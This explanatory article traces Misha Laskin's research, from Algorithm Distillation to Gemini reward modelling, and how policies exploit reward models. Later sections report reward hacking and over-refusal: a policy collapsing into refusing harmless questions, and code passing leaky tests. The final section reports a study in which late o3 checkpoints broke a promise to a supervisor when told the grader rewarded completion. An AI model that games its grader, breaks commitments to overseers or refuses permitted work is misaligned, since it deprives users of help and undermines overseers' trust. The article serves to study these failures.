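# Misha Laskin's work on reinforcement learning and reward modeling for Google's Gemini

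## From game-playing agents to language models, 2019 to 2022

Misha Laskin is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Reflection AI, a New York company that builds language models for anyone to download and modify. He founded it in March 2024 with Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked with him at Google DeepMind. The company made its first release in October 2026, and Laskin gave its valuation as $25 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Before Reflection, he worked on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in Reflection, he said that he led the training of Gemini's reward models, which score an answer as people would judge it (*Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*).

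Laskin's account is of interest because he took part in this stage of training, about which the large AI companies publish little. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who interviewed him for the Manifold podcast episode *Misha Laskin, Reflection.ai* (2025), said he always has to guess what the developers of Gemini or OpenAI's models are doing. However, Laskin is nearly the only source on his own share of the work, and he gave these interviews after leaving Google, when he had a company to promote.

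### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function from what the system observes to a probability for each action it could take. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the policy is a language model, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model often receives a reward only after completing its answer.

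A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, before any RL, by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. Post-training covers everything after that, including RL and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. For chatbots, the standard method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

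Laskin explains pre-training and post-training through AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players' moves, which took it "from zero to pretty good", as he told Sequoia Capital. It then played games of its own, and RL reinforced the moves that led to wins. Pre-training corresponds to the imitation phase, except that the model becomes pretty good at almost everything people write about instead of at one game. Post-training corresponds to the RL phase, and Laskin describes it as "hardening good behavior".

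Imitation comes first because RL can only strengthen behavior that the policy already shows at least occasionally. A policy that never completes its task never earns a reward, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Imitation gets the policy to the point where some attempts succeed. DeepMind's later program AlphaGo Zero skipped imitation, started from random play and ended up stronger than AlphaGo, but Laskin considers Go a special case because a game ends fairly quickly and its rules determine who won. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, still relied heavily on imitation.

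Laskin says the comparison is inexact in one respect. The outcome of the game determined AlphaGo's reward, while a chatbot's reward is an estimate that the policy can learn to exploit. For that reason, he regards AlphaGo's RL phase as much more sophisticated than anything Gemini's developers could usefully apply at the time.

### From physics to general agents

Laskin studied physics at Yale and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at the University of Chicago, then ran a startup that predicted how much inventory retailers would need. AlphaGo drew him to AI. Around 2018 or 2019 he began working on a list of research problems that OpenAI had published, and he sent its researchers so many questions that one of them introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, who runs a laboratory for robotics and RL at Berkeley. Abbeel took him on as a postdoctoral researcher.

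He stayed about two and a half years. According to Sequoia Capital's profile of Reflection's founders, he worked on agents that learn from raw pixels, and his most cited paper from the period was *Decision Transformer*, which treated RL as a sequence prediction problem. In 2021 he interviewed with Volodymyr Mnih, who was setting up a general agents team for DeepMind in Toronto. Mnih was first author on the work on deep Q-networks (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen and began the era of RL with deep neural networks.

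The word "general" in the team's name referred to a quality RL then lacked. RL had produced superhuman players of Go and StarCraft, but each could play only one game. Laskin likes to point out that AlphaGo could not play tic-tac-toe. The same algorithm could master a second game only by training a new policy from scratch, which required enormous resources. In the 2024 interview, he asked where the data for all the other tasks would come from if one task takes 6 billion steps of experience, though he did not tie the figure to a particular system. Outside games, most useful tasks also lack a reliable signal of success that is easy to obtain.

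In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) still share Laskin's diagnosis. They write that traditional RL learns a policy for a single task from a vast number of interactions and typically has to start over for the next one.

### Algorithm Distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), one of Laskin's papers at DeepMind, addressed the problem directly. It began as a hackathon project with Mnih, who recalls that they wanted to see whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, would improve itself on unfamiliar tasks if they trained it to mimic an RL algorithm. The paper lists Laskin as Michael Laskin, joint first author with Luyu Wang.

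Researchers had already trained transformers, such as the Decision Transformer, to imitate recorded behavior in games, but these systems did not get better through practice. DeepMind's Gato needed an expert's demonstration to take up a new task. Laskin and his colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Some systems had learned from experts that were no longer improving, while others had learned from agents that were still improving, but with context windows too short to show the improvement. The Decision Transformer's window for Atari covered 10 to 17 moves, in games that can last thousands of moves.

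Their remedy has two steps. First, they ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each complete learning history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action at every point in those histories, minimizing the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

where the sum runs over all tasks and time steps, a_t is the action the learning agent took, o_t is what it observed at that moment, h_{t−1} is everything that had happened before, and θ stands for the transformer's weights. The loss is high when the transformer gives a low probability to what the agent did next. Because the agent gets better as its history goes on, accurate prediction requires the transformer to anticipate a somewhat better player than the one in its window.

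At test time the transformer's weights stay fixed. It starts a new task with an empty context window, which fills with its attempts and rewards as it acts. If it has learned the pattern of improvement, its later attempts should beat its earlier ones. This is called in-context reinforcement learning because the improvement comes from the attempts and rewards in the context.

The researchers chose tasks in which an agent can discover the goal only through the reward. They compared the method with the source algorithm and two other baselines, Expert Distillation and RL². Expert Distillation used the same transformer and the same long context window but trained only on expert play, so the comparison shows how much seeing the learning process helps. RL², an earlier method, learns to adapt by interacting directly with the training tasks. The researchers trained it for a billion steps and treated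 its final performance as an approximate upper bound.

| Environment | What the agent must find | Result for Algorithm Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Bandit | The levers that pay, among 10, in 100 pulls | Nearly as good as the source algorithm, even with the pattern of payouts reversed |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | Matched RL² |
| Dark Room (Hard) | The same on a 17 × 17 grid, with a single reward | Matched RL² |
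| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | Matched RL²; near-optimal on mostly unseen tasks |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, from pixel images | Within 13% of RL² |

Expert Distillation failed to learn in most of these settings because it was trained only on agents that knew where to go, so it had no model of searching. The bandit was the hardest test of generalization. During training the odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time, and at test the even-numbered ones were. RL² handled new tasks that followed the training pattern but not the reversal, while Algorithm Distillation handled both.

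In-context learning appeared only when the window held roughly one whole episode (one attempt at the task), and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. It also required varied training tasks. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible combinations of key and door. Transformers trained on 18 or fewer of them learned nothing on new combinations, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

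According to Mnih, Laskin and his colleagues were most excited that the transformer learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. But the source algorithms ran up to 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and the transformer studied the record of one copy at a time, so each record showed progress that came from the experience of all the copies. The team therefore repeated the test with a single agent and kept only every tenth episode of its history, so that the transformer saw improvement at ten times the natural speed. It again learned much faster than its source. This is a real gain on the new task, but the comparison leaves out the thousands of complete training runs that produced the histories. The source algorithms also reached slightly better final performance, although they needed a separate network for every task.

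The paper partly solved the problem of narrowness. It replaced retraining with practice, but mostly within one small family of tasks at a time. The authors wrote that the main obstacle was episode length, because episodes in most environments of interest are too long for several to fit in the window of the transformers they used. Moeini and colleagues credit the paper with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning" and call it a milestone, chiefly for the bandit result. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) count it among the foundations of the field, whose open problems now include environments that change midway and make part of the accumulated history misleading.

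### "The best meta learner"

The general aim of such work is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a system picks up a new task from very few examples. By 2025 Laskin thought that a much cruder method had achieved this before the specialists did. He told Manifold that the best meta-learning algorithm had turned out to be "just Next Token Prediction on the internet". A pre-trained language model can learn this way when it sees a few worked examples in its prompt and continues the task. In the 2024 interview, he explained that the internet amounts to a huge collection of tasks, such as a question-and-answer site for programmers or an encyclopedia.

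Algorithm Distillation makes the remark easier to understand. Its loss has the same form as in pre-training, but with actions instead of words, and it also depended on many tasks and a long context window. But Laskin's team had to generate its data, thousands of learning histories for one kind of room or maze, whereas the internet already contained more varied data than any laboratory could have produced.

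The remark skips over the 2022 paper's distinction between learning from examples in a prompt and learning from one's own trial and error. The few-shot prompting that Laskin had in mind shows only the first. Evidence for the second in language models came later. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt a task repeatedly, each time with all their earlier answers in the prompt and only a numerical reward beside each one. The answers improved over the rounds on tasks including arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, and performance fell when the researchers removed the rewards. So ordinary language models can do a version of what Algorithm Distillation trained small transformers to do, without training on learning histories made for the purpose.

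### ChatGPT at NeurIPS

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Laskin was in New Orleans for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and was due to give a talk that afternoon. He told Manifold that he had "some kind of dissociative moment" and wondered why he was speaking about anything else. He tried the chatbot the same day. He found it weak and not at all autonomous, but it would answer questions about almost anything, and he liked how it wrote up code as if for a blog post.

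As Laskin saw it, his team had been trying to make powerful, narrow agents general, while this system was already general but not very capable. "We were looking at it completely the wrong way," he later told Sequoia Capital. He gave this account in hindsight, more than two years after the event, and his company is built on combining the two lines of research. He does not claim to have seen the whole plan that afternoon, and he dates his decision to scale up RL on language models to after the launch of Gemini 1.5.

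When he got home from the conference, he dropped his other projects and joined a small group at Google working on language models, which became the RL and RLHF team for Gemini. Some of his earlier work was relevant to the new job. At DeepMind he had also studied how to define rewards for agents whose tasks have no clear score, a problem that chatbot developers face with every answer.

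## Training the reward models for Gemini, 2023 to early 2024

Laskin told Sequoia Capital that he led reward model training, which he called a key part of RLHF, and that Antonoglou led the RLHF effort. In March 2025 he told Manifold that he had worked on the infrastructure and methods for both RLHF and reward model training. Some of his colleagues had already started on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their work overlapped with his because both relied on RL, but he was not on the reasoning team.

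Some later descriptions credit Laskin with a larger role. The notes to The MAD Podcast's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025) describe him as "leading RLHF for Google Gemini", but by Laskin's own account that was Antonoglou's role. Endeavor's *Ioannis Antonoglou*, a profile from a network that supports entrepreneurs, also names Antonoglou as the leader of the RLHF team. London Tech Week's *Misha Laskin*, a speaker biography, mentions only "work on the Gemini models".

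### How well the record supports him

Several pages repeat that Laskin led reward modeling, but they add little evidence beyond his own account. One is Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Reflection*, which calls the firm Reflection's "first and long-term partner". Sequoia dates that partnership to 2024, so it was already an investor when it praised the founders' records. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China’s AI Edge* (2025) presents the claim as fact, but it also dates Reflection's founding a year too late.

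The best evidence from outside this circle is Google's technical report on the first generation of models, *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini* credits "Michael Laskin" as a core contributor, a rank that Google gave to hundreds of people and defined as having "significant impact throughout the project". Antonoglou ranks higher, as co-lead of "RL Techniques" with Julian Schrittwieser.

Nobody on the list has a title that mentions RLHF or reward models. Google split the related work among several leads. David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, co-led fine-tuning, Melvin Johnson led instruction tuning, and Amelia Glaese led human data. Slav Petrov set the technical direction for all post-training. The chatbot, first called Bard, had its own leads, and Hanzhao Lin, YaGuang Li and Yong Cheng shared responsibility for fine-tuning it.

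These credits are compatible with Laskin's account. Google reserved the title of lead for people who ran a whole sub-team throughout the project, so someone who ran reward model training within Antonoglou's sub-team would probably be listed as a core contributor. But hundreds of others have the same rank, and the credits do not show what any of them did. Laskin certainly worked on the project and plausibly led reward model training, but the evidence that he led it comes from him and his investors.

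### The training loop

Google published very little about this stage at first. In the first edition of the *Gemini* report, dated 6 December 2023, a footnote promised more detail before the largest model, Gemini Ultra, became generally available. HackerNoon's *Gemini*, a reprint of part of that edition, covers fine-tuning and RLHF in a few sentences. It does mention that Google used smaller models to test how much of each type of data to include. A later edition of the *Gemini* report outlines the whole loop:

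1. Google collects prompts that resemble real use, both single questions and longer conversations. Some come from vendors, some from licensed sources, and some are synthetic.
2. It fine-tunes the pre-trained model on good answers to such prompts. Human experts write some of these answers and models generate others, which people sometimes revise.
3. It samples several answers to the same prompt, and human raters pick the ones they prefer or give feedback on a single answer.
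4. It trains reward models on this feedback, so that their scores match the raters' preferences as closely as possible.
5. It runs RL on the policy, with the reward models providing the reward.
6. It collects new feedback, improves the reward models and runs RL again.

Raters compare answers because, for many tasks, comparing is easier than writing an ideal answer. For example, most people can tell which of two poems is better even if they could not have written either.

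Laskin described the same loop to Sequoia Capital, adding that the rankings come either from paid labelers or from users who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. His example was ChatGPT, however, and Google mentions only raters as the source of its reward model data. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates only one answer, so developers cannot use it directly in the usual preference formula, which requires a pair.

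### From comparisons to scores

In the standard method, the reward model is itself a language model, but its last layer outputs a single number instead of the next token. Nobody tells it what number an answer deserves. It has to find scores that explain the raters' choices, and the usual tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from the 1950s and ranks competitors by the results of paired contests. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

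P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all the comparisons in the data. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so it predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. If the rater did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

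A vote changes the scores more when the current scores made that choice less likely. In this example, the slope of the loss has a size of 0.27 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a vote for B, which narrows it. These effects cancel out when 73% of the votes go to A. With enough data, the gap therefore settles where the prediction matches the raters' actual split. If nine raters in ten preferred A, it would settle at about 2.2.

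One of the few practical findings in the *Gemini* report is that the usefulness of the feedback depended greatly on which prompts Google chose and how it sampled the candidate answers. This may be partly because a comparison barely changes the reward model if the model already predicts the result with near certainty, so collecting it wastes raters' expensive time.

The formula also uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both doesn't change the result, so a score has no meaning by itself. In Go, a reward of 1 means that the player won, whereas a reward model's score of 1.2 means only that raters would probably prefer this answer to one that scores lower on the same prompt.

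### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model is ready, RL adjusts the policy to write answers that score well. The textbook objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer that the policy π generates, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π_start, the fine-tuned model that RL started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures the distance between the two models as the average of log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the models behave identically and grows as the policy becomes more likely to generate answers that the starting model would rarely have produced.

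Suppose the starting model writes only the answers A and B from the example above, each half the time. At β = 1, the best policy under this objective writes A 73% of the time, the same as the predicted share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.1, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time. In general, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With a light penalty, a slight lead in score makes the policy write the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even if the reward model was wrong about which answer was better.

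Such errors are also a reason to repeat the loop. The reward model was trained on answers from earlier versions of the policy. As RL changes the policy, its answers look less like that data and the scores become less reliable, so Google collects new comparisons. The Gemini team describes RL as pushing "the boundaries" of the reward model while new data improves it. Running RL too long against a fixed reward model causes over-optimization, which Laskin regards as the fundamental problem of post-training.

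Google confirms the order of the steps, their repetition and the use of human preferences. It does not give the preference formula, the RL algorithm or any KL penalty, so both equations describe the standard method, not necessarily Gemini's. For its RLHF stage, Google cites a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who used the same preference formula and a KL penalty, so Gemini's method may have been similar.

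Laskin told Manifold that many people doubted whether RLHF was necessary and thought that carefully chosen fine-tuning data might do as well. The *Gemini* report includes a relevant comparison, in which raters judged two versions of the mid-sized Gemini Pro on questions about images, one with fine-tuning alone and one with fine-tuning and RLHF. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no preference, the version with RLHF scored +0.22 ± 0.06. The gain is clear but moderate, and it comes from one type of task judged by human raters, whose preferences RLHF is designed to satisfy.

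### A reward without raters

Collecting preferences is slow, and an agent with thousands of different goals would need a reward for each. Laskin had worked on this problem with Mnih's team at DeepMind, which published its results in December 2023 in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists "Michael Laskin" as one of 27 authors and credits him with "reward function research, paper writing". It appeared a year after he says he dropped his other projects, and it does not state when he contributed.

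The team asked whether an existing model could judge success without any further training. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and the two lists are similar if the sentence fits the picture. To compute a reward, the researchers compared the agent's current view with a description of its goal, and also with descriptions of other goals that served as wrong answers. They then converted the similarities into a probability:

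p = exp(s_goal / τ) / Σ exp(s_i / τ)

where s_goal is the similarity between the view and the goal, the sum runs over all the descriptions, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them. If p exceeded a fixed threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the attempt ended. Otherwise it received 0. With a single wrong answer, this is the same function as in the preference formula, with similarities divided by τ in place of scores.

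They tested the method in two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home in which the agent had to find an object, lift it, or put it next to another. AndroidEnv is an emulated phone on which the agent had to open one of ten common apps or, in a harder version, one of 60 apps that included those ten and 50 less familiar ones. The agent started from random behavior and never saw the true reward during training. Because these were simulations, the researchers could record the true reward separately and check whether it rose too.

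Training on CLIP's rewards also improved the agent's actual success rate on goals it had not trained on, although a steady gap remained between CLIP's rewards and actual success. As the team increased CLIP's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it scored recorded attempts more accurately, and agents trained on its rewards completed more tasks. The wording of the goal also mattered. "Screenshot of [the app] on Android" worked better than "Open [the app]", perhaps because captions on the internet tend to describe what a picture shows, not what someone should do.

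Two months earlier, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had reported a similar result with a simpler design that used the similarity itself as the reward. It also reported that the method works only if the underlying model is capable enough.

Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking, meaning that the true reward never fell while CLIP's reward kept rising. They limit this finding to their training budget, and a longer run might have ended differently. Their tasks were also easy for a reward model to judge, since a screenshot shows whether an app is open. The experiment shows that Laskin had worked with learned rewards for tasks with a definite outcome as well as with rewards for chat, a difference that matters for the lesson he took from Gemini. It is not evidence of how Google scored Gemini's answers.

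### "Nothing specific" to chat

Laskin told Sequoia Capital that his and Antonoglou's key insight from Gemini was that there was "nothing specific that was being done for chat". The models became good at chat because Google had collected data for it, and he argued that the same procedure should unlock other abilities if developers collected data for those. Even when pre-trained models failed to do what he wanted, he had noticed, they often seemed only "a nudge away". He and Antonoglou founded Reflection on this idea, so he had a commercial reason to state it strongly.

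The *Gemini* report partly supports his account. Google used the same post-training procedure for creativity, factuality and safety, but changed the data. For safety, the team listed about 20 types of harm, wrote or generated queries that might provoke them, collected preferences between the answers, and added these to the reward model's data. Tool use improved in a similar way, though through fine-tuning rather than RL. After training on examples of using tools such as search and programming, an early version of Gemini Pro went from 31% to 42% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

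But the data had to match the ability closely. Google found that text-only examples of safe behavior did not help when a harmful request included an image, so it had to build a separate set with images. Laskin's claim is about the procedure, and he accepted that the rest was largely "a data problem".

He also qualified the claim himself, saying that chat is subjective and needs different algorithms from tasks where the system objectively succeeds or fails. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a related point in August 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores what raters tend to like, not whether the answer solves the problem. He added that for many requests, such as summarizing an article, an objective reward is hard to define.

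Raters who see two wrong solutions to an equation can still prefer one of them, perhaps because it is better laid out. The preference loss then pushes that solution's score above the other's, and RL makes answers like it more common, whereas an objective reward would give both solutions zero.

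## How models exploit their reward models: the lesson of 2024

RL makes the highest-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake, so a reward model's mistakes do more harm than they would if the policy only came across them by chance. In the 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Laskin called this the hardest problem. Without a ground-truth reward, one that is correct by definition, he said the policy soon "finds holes in the reward model and exploits them".

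### A chatbot that stops answering

His example begins with a chatbot that produces harmful content or discusses subjects its developers want it to avoid. They add training data in which the chatbot responds to sensitive questions by apologizing and declining to answer, but include no examples in which it answers such a question well. Refusals therefore win every comparison on sensitive questions in the reward model's training data. Training only raises their score, so the reward model may score a refusal highly whatever the question. RL then makes refusals more common, and the policy can "collapse into a language model that just never answers your questions".

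Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, one error in the reward model can make a model refuse almost every question. Suppose the starting model refuses 1% of ordinary questions, and the reward model wrongly scores a refusal 2 points above a good answer. The policy that maximizes the objective then refuses 36% of the time when the penalty strength β is 0.5, and 99.6% of the time when β is 0.2.

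Laskin introduced the example with "suppose" and did not say it had happened to Gemini. But he thought many users had noticed ChatGPT or Gemini answering less often than before. He attributed much of this to flaws in the data that bad reward functions then amplified.

Needless refusals were common at the time. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), several prominent models of 2023 refused harmless requests because of a single word such as "kill", and a common test was to ask how to kill a Linux process (stop a program). Developers have since added the data missing from Laskin's example. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained its reward model on comparisons that rank a helpful answer to a safe question above a refusal.

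Missing data probably doesn't explain everything, though. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that simple changes to training have not substantially reduced needless refusals. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), even models trained with correct safety labels may refuse harmless questions, and existing methods do little to explain why.

### Measuring over-optimization

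Laskin recommended a paper on the problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which he called "very underrated". It measured how the real quality of a policy's answers changes as the policy learns to score higher on its reward model. Having people judge new answers at every stage would be expensive, so the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer.

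The gold model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization did not use.

They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. RL changes the policy itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the results:

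Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. α sets how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain later. This β is not the penalty strength from the RL objective.

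For best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than the starting model's. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even the largest test, with 60,000 answers per prompt, reached a d of only about 3.2. Getting to d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. The researchers had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, so the largest test tested a real prediction.

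The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). RL moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so equal values of d do not mean equal amounts of optimization. When the researchers compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. The refusals in Laskin's example are an error of this kind. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any gain in score would be real, but more optimization would still help.

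Laskin summarized the paper as showing that over-optimization happens at all scales and with every algorithm it used. That is accurate for the sizes tested, but it omits that larger proxies suffered less damage, with a smaller β and a higher peak. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The paper also gives little support to his remark that the policy gets "smart enough" to find the holes. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by today's standards. Gao and colleagues thought that more capable systems might one day actively manipulate the proxy, in which case their formulas might no longer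 hold.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to learn how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the policy's KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data, and that a larger budget risks over-optimization. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of running RL, so the rule still needs to be tested in actual training.

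These results make Laskin's pessimism look more reasonable than the 2022 paper alone does. More data helps, but the returns diminish steeply. Newer reward models still have serious gaps. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on 13 patterns of reward hacking and found severe failures on some of the patterns.

### Search with a bad judge

Laskin argued that even AlphaGo's search algorithm, which looked many moves ahead before choosing one, might not help much in RLHF, because the policy would hack the reward model before the search found anything interesting. He asked his interviewers to imagine a chess player whose judgment is really bad at every move, and who therefore gains nothing by planning ten moves ahead.

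Best-of-n is a very simple form of search, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that his claim is true only to a degree. Searching harder helps up to the peak, and a better reward model moves the peak further out, so the obvious remedy is to improve the reward model.

### Two remedies from DeepMind

In *RRM* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Liu, Xiong and colleagues tried to stop reward models from relying on features unrelated to the prompt. In ordinary preference data, both answers respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can predict many of the choices without considering the prompt. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, the model can be right 80% of the time by choosing the longer answer.

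Their method adds comparisons that include answers to other prompts. An answer that belongs to the prompt beats one that doesn't, and two answers that don't belong tie. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question therefore loses or ties, so the reward model has to take the question into account. The team began with 700,000 comparisons and ended with 2.4 million, after discarding added comparisons that an ordinary reward model already judged well.

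| Test | Ordinary reward model | Robust reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench, average | 80.61% | 84.15% |
| Accuracy on its hard chat questions | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Accuracy on its reasoning questions | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Win rate of best-of-8, adjusted for length | 36.87% | 47.68% |
| Win rate of best-of-64, adjusted for length | 40.52% | 62.82% |

The last two rows, which show how often the selected answers beat GPT-4's, bear directly on Laskin's argument about search. Going from 8 candidates to 64 added 15 points with the robust judge but less than 4 with the ordinary one, so the worse judge removed most of the benefit of search. Length accounts for much of this difference, since without the length adjustment the gains were about 10 points with the robust judge and 7 with the ordinary one.

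The drop in reasoning accuracy is a drawback, but Liu and colleagues suspect that irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and coding, where developers can also check answers in other ways. The method also targets only features that do not depend on the prompt. A stock refusal is such a feature because the same words fit any question, so the method should add comparisons in which a refusal taken from another prompt loses to a real answer. These comparisons would partly repair the data in Laskin's example, but the method cannot supply good answers to sensitive questions if the original data contains none.

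The second remedy is to keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. Google already repeated its training loop for Gemini with new feedback, and Gao and colleagues had estimated how much this might help. Under assumptions they did not test, their formula gives an extra gain of βd log k if developers divide RL into k rounds and train a new reward model for each.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the policy and the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. The policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, generated 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model included 100 small networks that each estimated which of two answers a person would choose. For each prompt, the algorithm selected the two answers on which these estimates varied most and obtained a choice between them. The reward model learned from these choices, and the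 policy then learned from the updated reward model.

The performance of earlier methods of this type tended to fall sharply, or "tank", after a certain amount of training. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reward signal. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. They also project that a million choices would match a billion with standard RLHF, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

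These experiments simulated human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The same model also judged the final results, so a policy that learned to exploit the model's errors would appear to have improved. The experiments show that updating the reward model makes much better use of feedback, but they leave open whether it also prevents over-optimization against real human preferences.

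### Is a ground-truth reward enough?

Both remedies try to make an estimated reward more accurate. Laskin thought a ground-truth reward would almost eliminate the problem: "you're kind of guaranteed success". He cited AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota as evidence. In 2025 he told Manifold that AlphaGo "never stopped improving" and could have become stronger with more resources.

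But even programming has no such reward. Laskin himself pointed out that code can pass its unit tests (small automatic checks) and still be wrong. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which describes a model also trained to write tests, reports that some incomplete tests passed the reward check during RL. One test checked only one of the two places in a program that it should have checked, so it could not reliably judge repairs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a test rejects a correct repair because it expects a message whose exact wording the task never specified.

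Errors in tests are also more harmful than random noise. As *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so RL keeps rewarding it. Random errors average out over training, and RL can tolerate a random error rate of up to 15% with little loss. Better checking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), RL training raised a checking model's rejection rate for incorrect repairs from 73.0% to 87.4%, so about one in eight still passed.

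A different concern is what the policy learns from being graded at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one RL run, given no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it had learned to expect its grader to reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers had to separate them.

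They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task, although it needed the tool to finish.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended far more on what the grader supposedly rewarded, even though the leadership wanted the opposite in each case. Coding style choices, such as single or double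 quotation marks, showed a similar trend on average across 14 sets of tasks.

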